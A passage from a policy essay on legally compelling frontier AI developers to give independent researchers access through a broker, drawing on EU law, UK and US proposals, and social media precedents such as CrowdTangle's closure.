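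The proposal required all social media companies to supply data, including cooperative ones, so it was not a conditional mandate. Its penalty, the loss of Section 230 immunity, could still work in a conditional mandate. The immunity is so valuable to a social media company that even a small chance of losing it might outweigh the burden of giving access. Once a company had lost it, private plaintiffs could sue without waiting for a reluctant official to act. However, the punishment has little to do with the offence. A company that withheld data from a university might become liable for a user's defamatory post, and would probably delete a great deal of lawful speech to protect itself. Officials who foresaw this might well decide not to impose the penalty.

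Threatening to withdraw Section 230 immunity would also put little pressure on AI developers, because it probably does not protect a company for text its own model writes. Congress could create a new liability shield for developers that take part and withdraw it from those that stop. That would give developers a reason to keep taking part, but people harmed by an AI system would lose the right to sue.

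The European Union's AI Act has a fallback that looks closer to a conditional mandate. The Act imposes duties on all providers of general-purpose models and lets them use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under Article 56(9), as adopted in 2024, the European Commission may issue common rules if the code is not finished by August 2, 2025, or if the EU's AI Office finds it inadequate. It can do this through an implementing act, which is much quicker than passing a new law. The Commission has not needed to, because the code came out in July 2025 and the Commission judged it adequate a few weeks later.

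This threat probably encouraged companies to help produce a credible code, since the Commission would otherwise write the rules itself. But it does little about an individual company that stays out. Meta's refusal to sign did not trigger the fallback, which depends on the quality of the code and not on who has signed it. Meta still has to meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does. Those duties do not include a requirement to give outside researchers access through a broker, and rules that implement them probably could not add that requirement.

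### A sample trigger for AI

A conditional mandate has to specify who is covered, what counts as taking part, who declares a failure, how long the developer has to fix it, what duty follows and when that duty ends. Here is an illustrative draft for AI.

1. The law covers any developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that sells access to a frontier model in the country. It applies to all the developer's frontier models, including those it uses only internally.
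2. A developer takes part if it gives a government-approved intermediary at least 20 business days with each model before release, or starting within a month of first internal use. It must accept nine in ten of the projects that the intermediary approves. It may remove only trade secrets and security details from publications, and researchers may disclose that it did so.
3. The intermediary or any researcher it has approved may report a failure. The regulator must rule within 30 days and publish its reasons.
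4. The developer then has 20 business days to correct the failure. It may use this period only once in two years.
5. If it does not, it must give a designated broker access to all its frontier models, including the ability to train them further, and pay the broker's costs. It owes a fine for each day of delay.
6. The duty ends after two years if the developer has complied throughout the second.

Clause 1 is meant to avoid Australia's mistake. A developer could avoid the mandate only by leaving the national market, which would be a serious loss in the United States or the EU but perhaps a tolerable one in a small country. Clause 3 lets researchers complain directly because an intermediary that needs the developer's goodwill may prefer to keep quiet.

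A developer could try to take part in name only by offering a year-old model, accepting three of 40 projects and demanding approval of every paper. Clause 2 rules out all of this. But a developer could also accept 36 of the 40 projects and reject the four that concern its model's most dangerous abilities. That would meet the nine-in-ten rule, so the quota is a bad test. A better clause would let a developer refuse a project only for a specific security reason, which the regulator could review.

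The same developer might take a week to answer each question, so that 20 days of access yield five days of work. The law could exclude days when testers are waiting on the developer. The cure period also needs to change, because a developer could withhold a model from testers, release it, and offer access on the last permitted day. This would formally correct the failure, but too late for testing before launch. Legislators should probably allow no cure for a missed pre-release test.

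A developer could probably evade any redraft of the mandate by calling most of the interesting evidence a trade secret. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment might well have satisfied clause 2.

### Doing the minimum, and governments that hesitate

One objection to any trigger is that companies will do the least that avoids it, and Meta's 13 deals suggest that they will. Hansen (1997) cautioned in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* that voluntary agreements might leave society worse off. An agreement that did just enough to avoid a weak trigger could have that effect by preventing a stronger law.

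Some publishers wanted the Australian law to spell out which deals a platform had to make. In 2022 the Treasury favored keeping the test vague, replying that the broad wording may have encouraged platforms to sign more deals than they thought necessary, to be safe. That is plausible for Google, which was still signing agreements in May 2022, but less plausible for Meta, which had stopped the year before and suffered no penalty.

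A legal minimum still has value if legislators set it high enough, because the voluntary system has no minimum. The developers that let METR into their offices do so because *r* is large for them, and a trigger would not remove those benefits. Some might still reduce access to the legal minimum, particularly if a rival had done so without criticism. A conditional mandate is therefore more useful for keeping a reluctant developer participating than for deepening the access that a willing one already gives.

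The other objection is that governments won't use the power, and Australia's experience strongly supports it. Ministers could designate a platform from March 2021 but did not do so even after Meta had openly withdrawn. Their hesitation was partly rational, because publishers told Treasury that existing contracts would terminate if the minister designated the platform. Using the power could therefore have ended the deals it was meant to protect. A government would face the same worry about an AI developer that was failing university researchers but still giving the government's own security testers early access to every model.

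Foreign pressure adds to the reluctance. The White House called the new Australian charge "foreign extortion" while it was still a draft (Gray, 2026, *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice*), and Meta argued that it breached Australia's trade agreement with the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). After the law passed, experts told the Public Interest Journalism Initiative, an Australian research group, that US retaliation was almost certain but that Australia could withstand it (PIJI, 2026, *If the US takes a swing over the NBI*). Most leading AI developers outside China are American, so Britain or Canada would have to expect similar treatment. Congress would not face that pressure, but opponents would tell it that enforcement helps China.

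Legislators can reduce the discretion, as Australia did by making the charge due automatically. The sample law does this more weakly by requiring a ruling within 30 days. Smaller first penalties would also help, because a regulator will impose a daily fine more readily than strip a company of legal immunity.

An automatic trigger would prevent officials from hesitating to apply the mandate, but it would also make minimal participation easier. Such a trigger has to rest on things officials can count, such as days of access or projects accepted, and a developer can satisfy a count while giving researchers very little. A trigger based on whether access was good enough to answer the research question would catch more evasion, but someone in government would have to make a contestable judgement against a powerful company. The most workable compromise is probably to make the countable failures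 trigger the mandate automatically and have a regulator judge the quality of access. That regulator should not depend on developers for early access to their models, as AISI and CAISI do, so neither is a good candidate.

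## The case for a legal duty to supply access to a designated broker

A statutory access duty applies whether or not a company is cooperating, so nobody has to decide whether it has stopped. But the duty also burdens developers who were already giving good access.

### Bad findings and missing tests

A developer that gives access voluntarily has the most reason to stop when researchers' findings would be unfavorable, and it often knows in advance that they will be because it tests its own models first.

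Suppose that developers release 100 models, and that outside researchers would find a serious flaw in ten of them. The developers find six of those flaws in their own tests and keep those six models away from outsiders. Researchers then examine the other 94 models and find serious flaws in four, a rate of about 4%, when the true rate is 10%. The public would be badly misinformed about how common serious flaws are, even if every published test were honest.

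What economists call unravelling can lead developers to have their models tested voluntarily, but only if readers know that a developer with an untested model could have arranged a test. If readers then assume the worst about any untested model, a developer with a mediocre model will have it tested to show that it isn't terrible, and eventually only the worst models stay untested. In practice, a developer can blame a tight schedule or a security concern for a missing test, and it may not even have had a choice. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the Trump administration for a time blocked testing bodies outside the US from seeing frontier models. Under a duty with few exceptions, a missing test would be much more suspicious.

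A legal duty would also bind developers that stay out of voluntary arrangements. It would cover Meta, for example, which has stayed out of several and gave METR access only on terms it could decline the next time.

A legal duty might also benefit developers who are willing to give access. If one company submits to a month of testing and its rival does not, the first loses a month of sales. It might therefore want every company to submit to testing but refuse to be the only one that does.

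Under a legal duty, developers would still be tempted to hide bad results, but doing so would cost them more. If the maximum fine were 3% of annual revenue, roughly the ceiling for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would face a fine of at most $600 million. If it put its chance of receiving the full fine at one in four, the expected cost would be $150 million, and holding back its best model for a month could easily cost more. A regulator that could stop the release would have far more leverage, although that power brings back Sacks's worry about queues.

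### Testing, auditing and research access

People who call for "mandatory testing" or "independent verification" could have any of three duties in mind.

| Duty | Who examines the developer | Who chooses the question | Who normally sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit to government testing | Officials, or experts they appoint | The government | The government and the developer |
| Submit to an audit | An independent auditor | The law, or the standard it refers to | The developer and often a regulator, sometimes with a public summary |
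| Admit researchers through a broker | Researchers the broker has approved | The researchers | The public, after a check for secrets |

Suppose a new model gives good advice on making a nerve agent, but only to people who write in Farsi. Government testers would find this if their tests included Farsi, and might classify the result. An auditor would check whether the developer had run the chemical weapons tests its safety policy requires, and might pass the developer because the policy requires them only in English. A linguist studying how well safety training carries over between languages might find the flaw by asking a question nobody else had thought of, and could publish the finding in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw.

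One advantage of government testing is that officials can use classified knowledge about weapons that no university team should see. But a government with its own testing powers may see little need for a broker, and the linguist would then be no better off.

### Who wants compulsion, and what they ask for

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or deter a release if it judged the risk unacceptable based on the tests. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises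 and inspects.

Amodei used to accept much of the argument that law would lag behind the science. He writes that legislation in 2023 or 2024 might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws first. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to legislate against, and cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

He proposes a duty to submit to testing by officials or by something like an auditor. His list includes no broker and no access for independent researchers, so it would not give access to a psychologist studying how chatbots affect teenagers. A threshold based on computing power could also miss a model that reached the frontier through better algorithms.

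Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It also predicted accusations like the one Sacks made in August, that Anthropic wanted strict rules to entrench itself. But Anthropic would also give up its freedom to decide which of its models outsiders test.

British MPs have hardened their position since 2024. That year, a Commons committee worried that the institute now called AISI might struggle to see models before release without the power to compel access, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name developers that withheld their models, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*.

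By November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed a "lack of statutory powers for model access" as the second of ten gaps in the UK's framework and recommended closing all ten (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a developer disagree about safety.

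The access gap appears to concern the state's own testers. The committee treats the lack of independent verification and the lack of power to halt a deployment as separate gaps. The government could therefore close the access gap by letting AISI demand models, without helping university researchers.

The committee's chair raised some of these points with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on November 30. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. Burnham proposed four principles, including verification by independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Byrne raised Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence and asked whether the labs would cooperate. Burnham said he had spoken to leading labs, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. He presented the principles as the start of a conversation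 before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, so they do not yet bind any company.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain and that developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. The committee wants a new oversight body for the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). Its main concern is redress for people harmed by AI rather than research access.

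The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something closer to a broker. The federation objects that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Its clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators, making them less dependent on the companies they examine. But accreditation alone does not oblige developers to give evaluators access, so a law would need to require it.

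### How Article 40 of the DSA works

The EU already imposes the third kind of duty on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there, but not on AI developers as such. Under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform must give vetted researchers the data they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or children's health, or to judge whether the platform's countermeasures work. The procedure for getting this data has five steps.

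1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the EU country where the platform is based, or to the regulator at home, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can keep the data secure and that the project needs it. They must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
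2. The regulator in the platform's country decides whether to approve the researcher and the project. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, allow it 80 working days.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the deadline and the means of access.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only because it does not have the data, or because access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the researcher's needs, and the regulator rules on the proposal within 15 days.
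5. The platform supplies the data. If it refuses, it risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Under step 4, a platform that cites trade secrets has to offer a substitute, and someone outside the company decides whether it is good enough. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can usually refuse. The platform also has no right to approve the researcher's paper.

For AI, step 2 would need to be much faster. Eighty working days is about four months, so a team that applied on launch day might get access to a model that was about to become obsolete. An AI law could provide for vetting people and institutions in advance, so that only the project needs approval when a model is released. How well Article 40 has worked in practice is a separate question from its design.

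### Health data access bodies

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, gives the broker a larger role. Each member state must designate at least one health data access body. Hospitals, insurers, drug companies and other holders of health data will have to make listed types of data available through these bodies, even if they dislike the research.

A researcher applies to the body for a permit, and the body normally has three months to decide. It then requests the data from the holder, which normally has three months to supply it. The body removes or replaces identifying details and puts the data in a secure computing environment. The researcher works there and can take out only results that contain no personal data. The researcher must publish the findings within 18 months of finishing. The body, not the data holder, decides how to protect trade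 secrets, and it can refuse a permit if no safeguard is adequate. Most of these duties apply only from March 2029.

The main difference from Article 40 is where the data goes. A DSA regulator orders the platform to open its own systems or send the data to the researcher, while a health data access body takes custody of the data. Both methods could be useful for AI. The developer should keep the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and provide access to them on its own hardware, because a broker that collected weights would be a major target for thieves. But a broker could reasonably hold incident reports, transcripts of internal tests and samples of anonymised conversations, which many researchers could then use without asking the developer each time.

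### What EU law requires of AI developers

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission conduct its own evaluations of general-purpose AI models. It can do this when a provider's documents don't settle whether the provider is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks posed by the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It must give reasons for its request, set a deadline and state the possible fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers have applied since August 2026.

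Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models on its behalf. A university researcher might therefore get access to a closed model, but only to answer the Commission's question. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, which largely leaves out models that a developer uses only internally.

The AI Act's code of practice comes closer to research access. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none.

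After release, signatories also agree to give "an adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against those who test in good faith. They can delay publication of findings by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as a finding that would increase the danger. OpenAI's published contract terms are much stricter on testers, who need written approval to publish.

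The weakness of these terms is that the developer still chooses the evaluators, and a company can decline to sign, as Meta did. A legislature that wanted a broker could copy the terms almost word for word, make them compulsory and let the broker choose the researchers. For companies that have already signed, this would be a smaller change than it sounds.

### Britain, Congress and Illinois

The British government has moved quickly, though not towards a broker. On September 23 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Byrne's committee only that he was considering the full range of interventions. On October 12 he told Parliament, in a statement titled *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks. A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

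Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a broader and more hostile reading. She says the government could inspect AI companies, test their systems, make developers run tests and penalise those that refused. The powers would reach foreign developers through their British customers, because the developer of a model that an energy company or data centre relied on could count as a critical supplier.

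These descriptions are compatible, since a power to investigate incidents may have to be broad. How ministers would use it depends on secondary legislation, which will follow a consultation with industry. MPs considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The clause covers government inspection and testing, and neither account mentions a right for outside researchers to apply for access.

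In the United States, opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate on September 29, 2026, and federal testing still depends on CAISI's voluntary agreements. Two weeks later, the White House and leading AI companies had a new voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

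Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. Annual audits are better for checking a company's procedures, such as whether it follows its own safety policy, than for checking any one model, because a developer may release several models between audits. The law also gives researchers no general right to investigate their own questions.

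### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Developers will object that a compulsory broker would spread their trade secrets, which is a real risk with the deeper levels of access. In the United States they may also have a constitutional claim. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets in pesticide data were property, and that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. But a company that submitted data knowing the law allowed disclosure had no such claim. A statute that set clear disclosure rules before developers handed over their material would therefore be easier to defend than one that changed the rules afterwards.

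A duty to supply access need not make developers' secrets public, because researchers can see them under a confidentiality agreement and leave them out of their papers. When researchers and the developer disagree about whether something is secret, the broker can decide, as the regulator does under Article 40. In the case of METR's November assessment, a broker might have agreed with most of Anthropic's redactions, but readers would have benefited from having the broker's judgment as well as Anthropic's.

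Model weights need stronger protection because a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards, and no court order could get them back. If the weights stay with the developer, white-box researchers can still send their code to run there or work on site.

A legal duty would make one security problem worse, because a developer could no longer turn away a researcher whose laptop security looks careless if the broker had approved them. The law could treat security objections as Article 40 does, by making the developer propose a safer method. It should also make the broker liable for leaks by its own staff, which would encourage the broker to be strict.

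### Compelled speech

American developers could also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. A law that made developers publish an assessment of their own models' political bias could fail in court for the same reason.

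A duty to provide access is easier to defend than a duty to make a statement, because the developer opens a system and researchers publish their own conclusions under their own names. This is more like a factory inspection, though inspections have constitutional limits too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must be able to contest a demand for their guest records before a neutral decision-maker, without first being punished for refusing. A developer would need a similar chance to contest a broker's request, and a short appeal would probably be enough.

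Requests for a version of the model without safety training are harder to defend, because a developer might argue that the state was forcing it to create speech it found abhorrent. The law could avoid most of this dispute by covering only versions that the developer already has. OpenAI, for example, gives some testers a "helpful-only" model.

### Who controls the broker

A statutory broker would not depend on developers' goodwill, but it would face other pressures. It would hire people who had worked for the developers or hoped to, and ministers would set its budget. A government could also push it to harass a company that ministers disliked. Amodei wants protections against political favouritism for this reason.

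The FAA, his chosen model, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A broker short of specialists could easily end up relying on developers in a similar way, letting them design the tests of their own models.

Having several brokers would help if every developer had to accept applications from all of them. A researcher whom one broker had rejected could then try another, and no single captured office could shut out a whole line of research. If each developer could choose its broker instead, the most lenient would get the most business, as can happen with private evaluators. With several brokers, more people would also handle sensitive material. A small country probably can't staff more than one broker, and would do better to publish every refusal with reasons, let researchers appeal, and fund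 the broker through a fixed levy that ministers can't cut after an embarrassing report.

### Developers abroad

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that the firms that make most of the leading models are based in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A country can still make access a condition of selling to its residents, which is how the DSA and the AI Act bind American companies.

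Smith thinks Britain is in a poor position to impose conditions, because it has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own and needs foreign models to defend its computer systems. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She attributes the delays to regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so a duty to admit testers or researchers cannot have caused the 7%. The EU figure is four percentage points higher, and that modest gap is a better guide to how many more releases developers might delay or withhold under stricter digital rules, although it reflects data protection and competition law as well as the AI Act.

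A bigger problem for Britain is that the US government could forbid access that British law requires. The Trump administration has already stopped foreign testers from seeing American models once, and a developer facing contradictory orders would probably obey the US government because it can jail the developer's executives. A British duty would therefore work best if research done through a trusted foreign broker counted as compliance.

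Chinese developers often release their models' weights, so researchers can test the models without permission. A legal duty could also give them training records, internal test results and early access, but a company with no British office or revenue could ignore it. The committee wants a global convention on AI safety to deal with cases like this, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one during its G20 presidency in 2027.

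## What happened to voluntary research access at social media companies

A legal duty is worth imposing only if voluntary access is likely to fail. Social media companies have been giving researchers access for longer than AI developers have, and critics say their record shows that companies cut back voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient.

The claim that companies cut research access when it becomes inconvenient is close to a truism if "inconvenient" covers anything a company dislikes, including expense and legal risk, since companies seldom end programmes they are happy with. The narrower claim worth testing is that companies cut access because of what outsiders found or were about to find. A company may instead be responding to a cost, a privacy rule or a new owner, so testing this claim requires checking what changed just before access shrank.

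### What CrowdTangle showed

CrowdTangle was a tool for searching public Facebook and Instagram posts and ranking them by the reactions, comments and shares they received. Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur created it in 2011 and offered it to publishers such as BuzzFeed and CNN (Kerr, 2024, *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry*). Facebook bought it in November 2016, Poynter (2016) reported, and made it free to newsrooms. By March 2017, 520 local newsrooms were using it, according to Poynter (2017).

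From 2018, Silverman's team tried to make Facebook the most transparent social media company and opened the tool to academics. In *Testimony of Brandon Silverman* (2022), he told a Senate subcommittee that his team had worked with local election boards across the United States in 2020 to spot misleading voting information. Researchers used the tool to uncover Russia-linked influence operations in Africa, and journalists at Rappler, a Philippine news site, used it to identify accounts spreading disinformation before national elections.

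Outsiders could also check whether Facebook enforced its own rules. Emmanuel Vincent, founder of the French fact-checking group Science Feedback, led a study of how Facebook penalised pages that repeatedly shared false news. Poynter (2022) reported that a page lost about half its traffic after sharing two false stories within 90 days, but the traffic recovered when the 90 days ended. In the preliminary results, repeat offenders did not seem to change their behaviour.

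### The dispute inside Facebook

In 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, began using CrowdTangle to tweet a daily list of the ten Facebook links with the most engagement. Right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino often dominated it. Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, reported that Facebook executives looked into the lists and found them accurate. But they argued that reach, the number of people who see a post, was the better measure.

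The executives had a point. A Nieman Lab reporter who had examined 173 people's feeds found that the most-seen publishers fell somewhere between Roose's lists and the one reach list that Facebook had released. *Addendum to: Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. It estimated that in December 2018 about 2.5% of clicks on links from Facebook went to fake news, but 7% when counting only links with more than 100 public shares in CrowdTangle. A study limited to those widely shared links would have made fake news's share of clicks look almost three times as large as it was.

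Several Facebook executives proposed answering the company's critics by publishing reach figures. Silverman replied that his team had already tested a ranking by reach, and that false and misleading stories rose to the top of that list too.

Roose later reported on emails between Facebook executives, which Gizmodo summarised. In September 2020 The Economist used CrowdTangle data to argue that Facebook's news feed favoured partisan outlets. Facebook's head of communications then sent colleagues an email headed "The trouble with CrowdTangle". Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, replied that "our own tools are helping journos to consolidate the wrong narrative". Alex Schultz, the chief marketing officer, wrote that giving outsiders more data to search would only produce different negative stories, and he preferred reports that Facebook compiled itself.

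Brian Boland, the Meta vice president whose division included CrowdTangle, left the company in November 2020. In *Testimony of Brian Thomas Boland* (2022), he told senators that Meta had tried to discredit the tool's data as public scrutiny grew. He also called the internal resistance to transparency understandable in some ways, since no law required transparency and the data often caused bad press.

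### A slow closure

In April 2021 Silverman told his staff that Facebook was breaking up their team of more than 50 people. The New York Times' *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* attributes this to a yearlong battle among executives over transparency. A Facebook spokesman told the Times that executives had only been discussing how to correct misreadings of the data, and that the company was developing a more comprehensive transparency strategy.

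Silverman left later that year. In January 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users, citing staffing constraints, according to Reuters' *Meta pauses new users from joining analytics tool CrowdTangle* (2022). Meta had created the shortage by disbanding the team. The next month it began an official process to shut the tool down, but paused it as the EU's DSA gained support, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Editor & Publisher's *Meta pulls support for tool used to keep misinformation in check*. By mid-2022 only five engineers kept CrowdTangle running, according to Rappler's *Things to know*. The research group AlgorithmWatch reported in *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* that the tool had gone 16 months without an update and had at times essentially broken down.

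On March 14, 2024, Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle in five months. The Mozilla Foundation and several dozen other signatories asked Meta to keep it running until January 2025, after the US presidential election. Dozens of groups, including Human Rights Watch, made a similar request in May, according to Ortutay's *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (2024). By Mozilla's count, more than 50,000 people signed letters and petitions. Members of Congress from both parties objected, and the European Commission sent Meta questions under the DSA, according to Fortune's *Meta pulled its disinformation tracker from Facebook* (2024). Meta closed the tool on August 14, as planned.

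*Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) describes a survey in which 32 of 36 respondents expected CrowdTangle's closure to hinder their work. The sample was small, and the coalition that ran the survey opposed the closure. Still, one academic institution said it would probably stop working with Facebook data.

### Meta's reasons and its critics' reasons

Meta told users that closing CrowdTangle would free resources for the Meta Content Library, a replacement designed with new data-sharing laws in mind. According to Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes* (2024), a spokesperson also said that misinformation research based on CrowdTangle "may have caused confusion" because the tool did not measure reach. Clegg said the company had built CrowdTangle for "a wholly different purpose".

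Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, called Clegg's account a "retcon", a term for rewriting a story's past to suit its present. She told Engadget (*Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool*) that Facebook employees had trained academics to use CrowdTangle and had been very enthusiastic about it. Facebook had promoted the tool to researchers for years, though Clegg was right that it began as something else.

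A third explanation is that Meta was losing interest in news. Axios' *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (2024) connected CrowdTangle's closure to Meta's move away from news and politics and towards viral videos. Two weeks before it announced the closure, Meta had said it would sign no new deals with Australian news publishers. Meta's declining interest in news explains the decision to close CrowdTangle in 2024 about as well as embarrassment does, particularly since Meta had not invested in the tool for years by then.

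The retreat does less to explain why Facebook broke up the team in 2021. The emails that Roose reported are about bad coverage, not costs or a change of strategy, and the break-up followed within seven months. Some of the witnesses had a stake in the matter, since Silverman and Boland were both campaigning for a transparency law and Roose's own lists were the subject of the quarrel. But the executives wrote the emails themselves, which makes CrowdTangle the best evidence that a company will cut access because of what outsiders find.

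### The NYU Ad Observatory

Researchers at New York University gathered some of their own data on Facebook's political ads by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the ones they saw, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021). On August 3, 2021, four months after it broke up the CrowdTangle team, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to its data interfaces. The company said the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames and links to people's profiles, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*.

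Facebook at first suggested that a 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had forced it to act. A spokesman then admitted to Wired that the settlement was not the reason (*U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research*). Two days after Facebook shut down the accounts, Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the suggestion was inaccurate (*Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, 2021). He added that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research (quoted in Senator Warner's office's *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory*, 2021).

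Laura Edelson, who led the research, said that Facebook cut her off hours after she told the company about a new plan. She wanted to study how disinformation had spread on Facebook around the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, according to WHYY's *Meta mum on election misinformation efforts as midterms loom*. The timing suggests that Facebook wanted to prevent a damaging finding, but it had first told the team to stop in October 2020, almost ten months earlier. Facebook had also just paid $5 billion over privacy failures, so it had good reason to worry about software that gathered links to profiles. Privacy caution and fear of bad findings explain this case about equally well, although Facebook damaged its credibility by citing a legal obligation it did not have.

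The case also differs from CrowdTangle because much of the data came from volunteers rather than from Facebook. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer banning researchers who test its public product through ordinary accounts.

### Twitter's new owner

In 2006 Twitter launched its application programming interface (API), which lets other software read posts in bulk. Researchers could use it for free for most of the next 16 years, and as a result they studied Twitter more than any other platform. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and in February 2023 the company told researchers that free access would end.

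The old academic plan gave researchers about 10 million tweets a month, according to The Japan Times (2023). A new $100-a-month plan allowed 10,000. Plans for heavier users cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month. Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don't forget Elon Musk* (2023) reprints a protest letter from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, the group that later surveyed CrowdTangle's users. The letter said that even the most expensive plan offered 80% fewer tweets than an older bulk service, at about 400 times the price. That implies the older service cost around $500 a month.

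Researchers told the coalition in early 2023 that the change would put more than 250 projects at risk. The coalition also expected it to end at least 76 long-term efforts, such as dashboards and shared code. In September the coalition surveyed 167 researchers and found that they had cancelled or halted more than 100 projects or moved them to other platforms, CJR's *Q&A* (2023) reports. The September count is better evidence because it measures what happened rather than what researchers expected, though a project that moved to Reddit was not necessarily a loss. Botometer, a tool for detecting automated accounts that Musk had cited in arguing about how many bots Twitter had, was a clear loss.

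About half of those surveyed also worried about legal trouble. In July 2023 the company, by then called X, had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had documented rising hate speech on the platform.

The lawsuit shows that X under Musk was hostile to at least some critical research. But X filed it five months after announcing the end of free access, and the new prices applied to businesses and hobbyists as well as to academics. The new owner's urgent need for revenue explains the change at least as well as a wish to avoid bad findings. Twitter's previous managers also tolerated unflattering research for more than a decade without closing the API, which is evidence against the idea that such research soon leads companies to end access.

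Researchers lost the data whatever the motive was. An access agreement that depends on a company's goodwill can end when someone else buys the company, even if the researchers and the previous managers did nothing to cause it.

### Why closures are a misleading sample

These cases are well known because access ended. Reporters rarely write about a data-sharing arrangement that lasts another year. Ingram noted that in May 2022, while Meta was letting CrowdTangle deteriorate, it promised vetted academics more detail on how political advertisers targeted its users. *Alternatives to Social Science One* (Levi and Rajala, 2020) describes less publicized partnerships, including several in which economists used Uber's data to study questions such as the gender pay gap.

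Suppose that companies run 40 access programmes and 20 of them produce embarrassing findings. Four of those 20 close, as does one of the other 20. Embarrassment then raises the risk of closure from 5% to 20%, but 16 of the 20 embarrassing programmes survive. Someone who reads only about closures will notice that four out of five followed an embarrassment and conclude that embarrassment usually leads to closure. The critics would be right that embarrassment makes closure more likely, but they would overstate the risk. Nobody knows the real numbers for social media.

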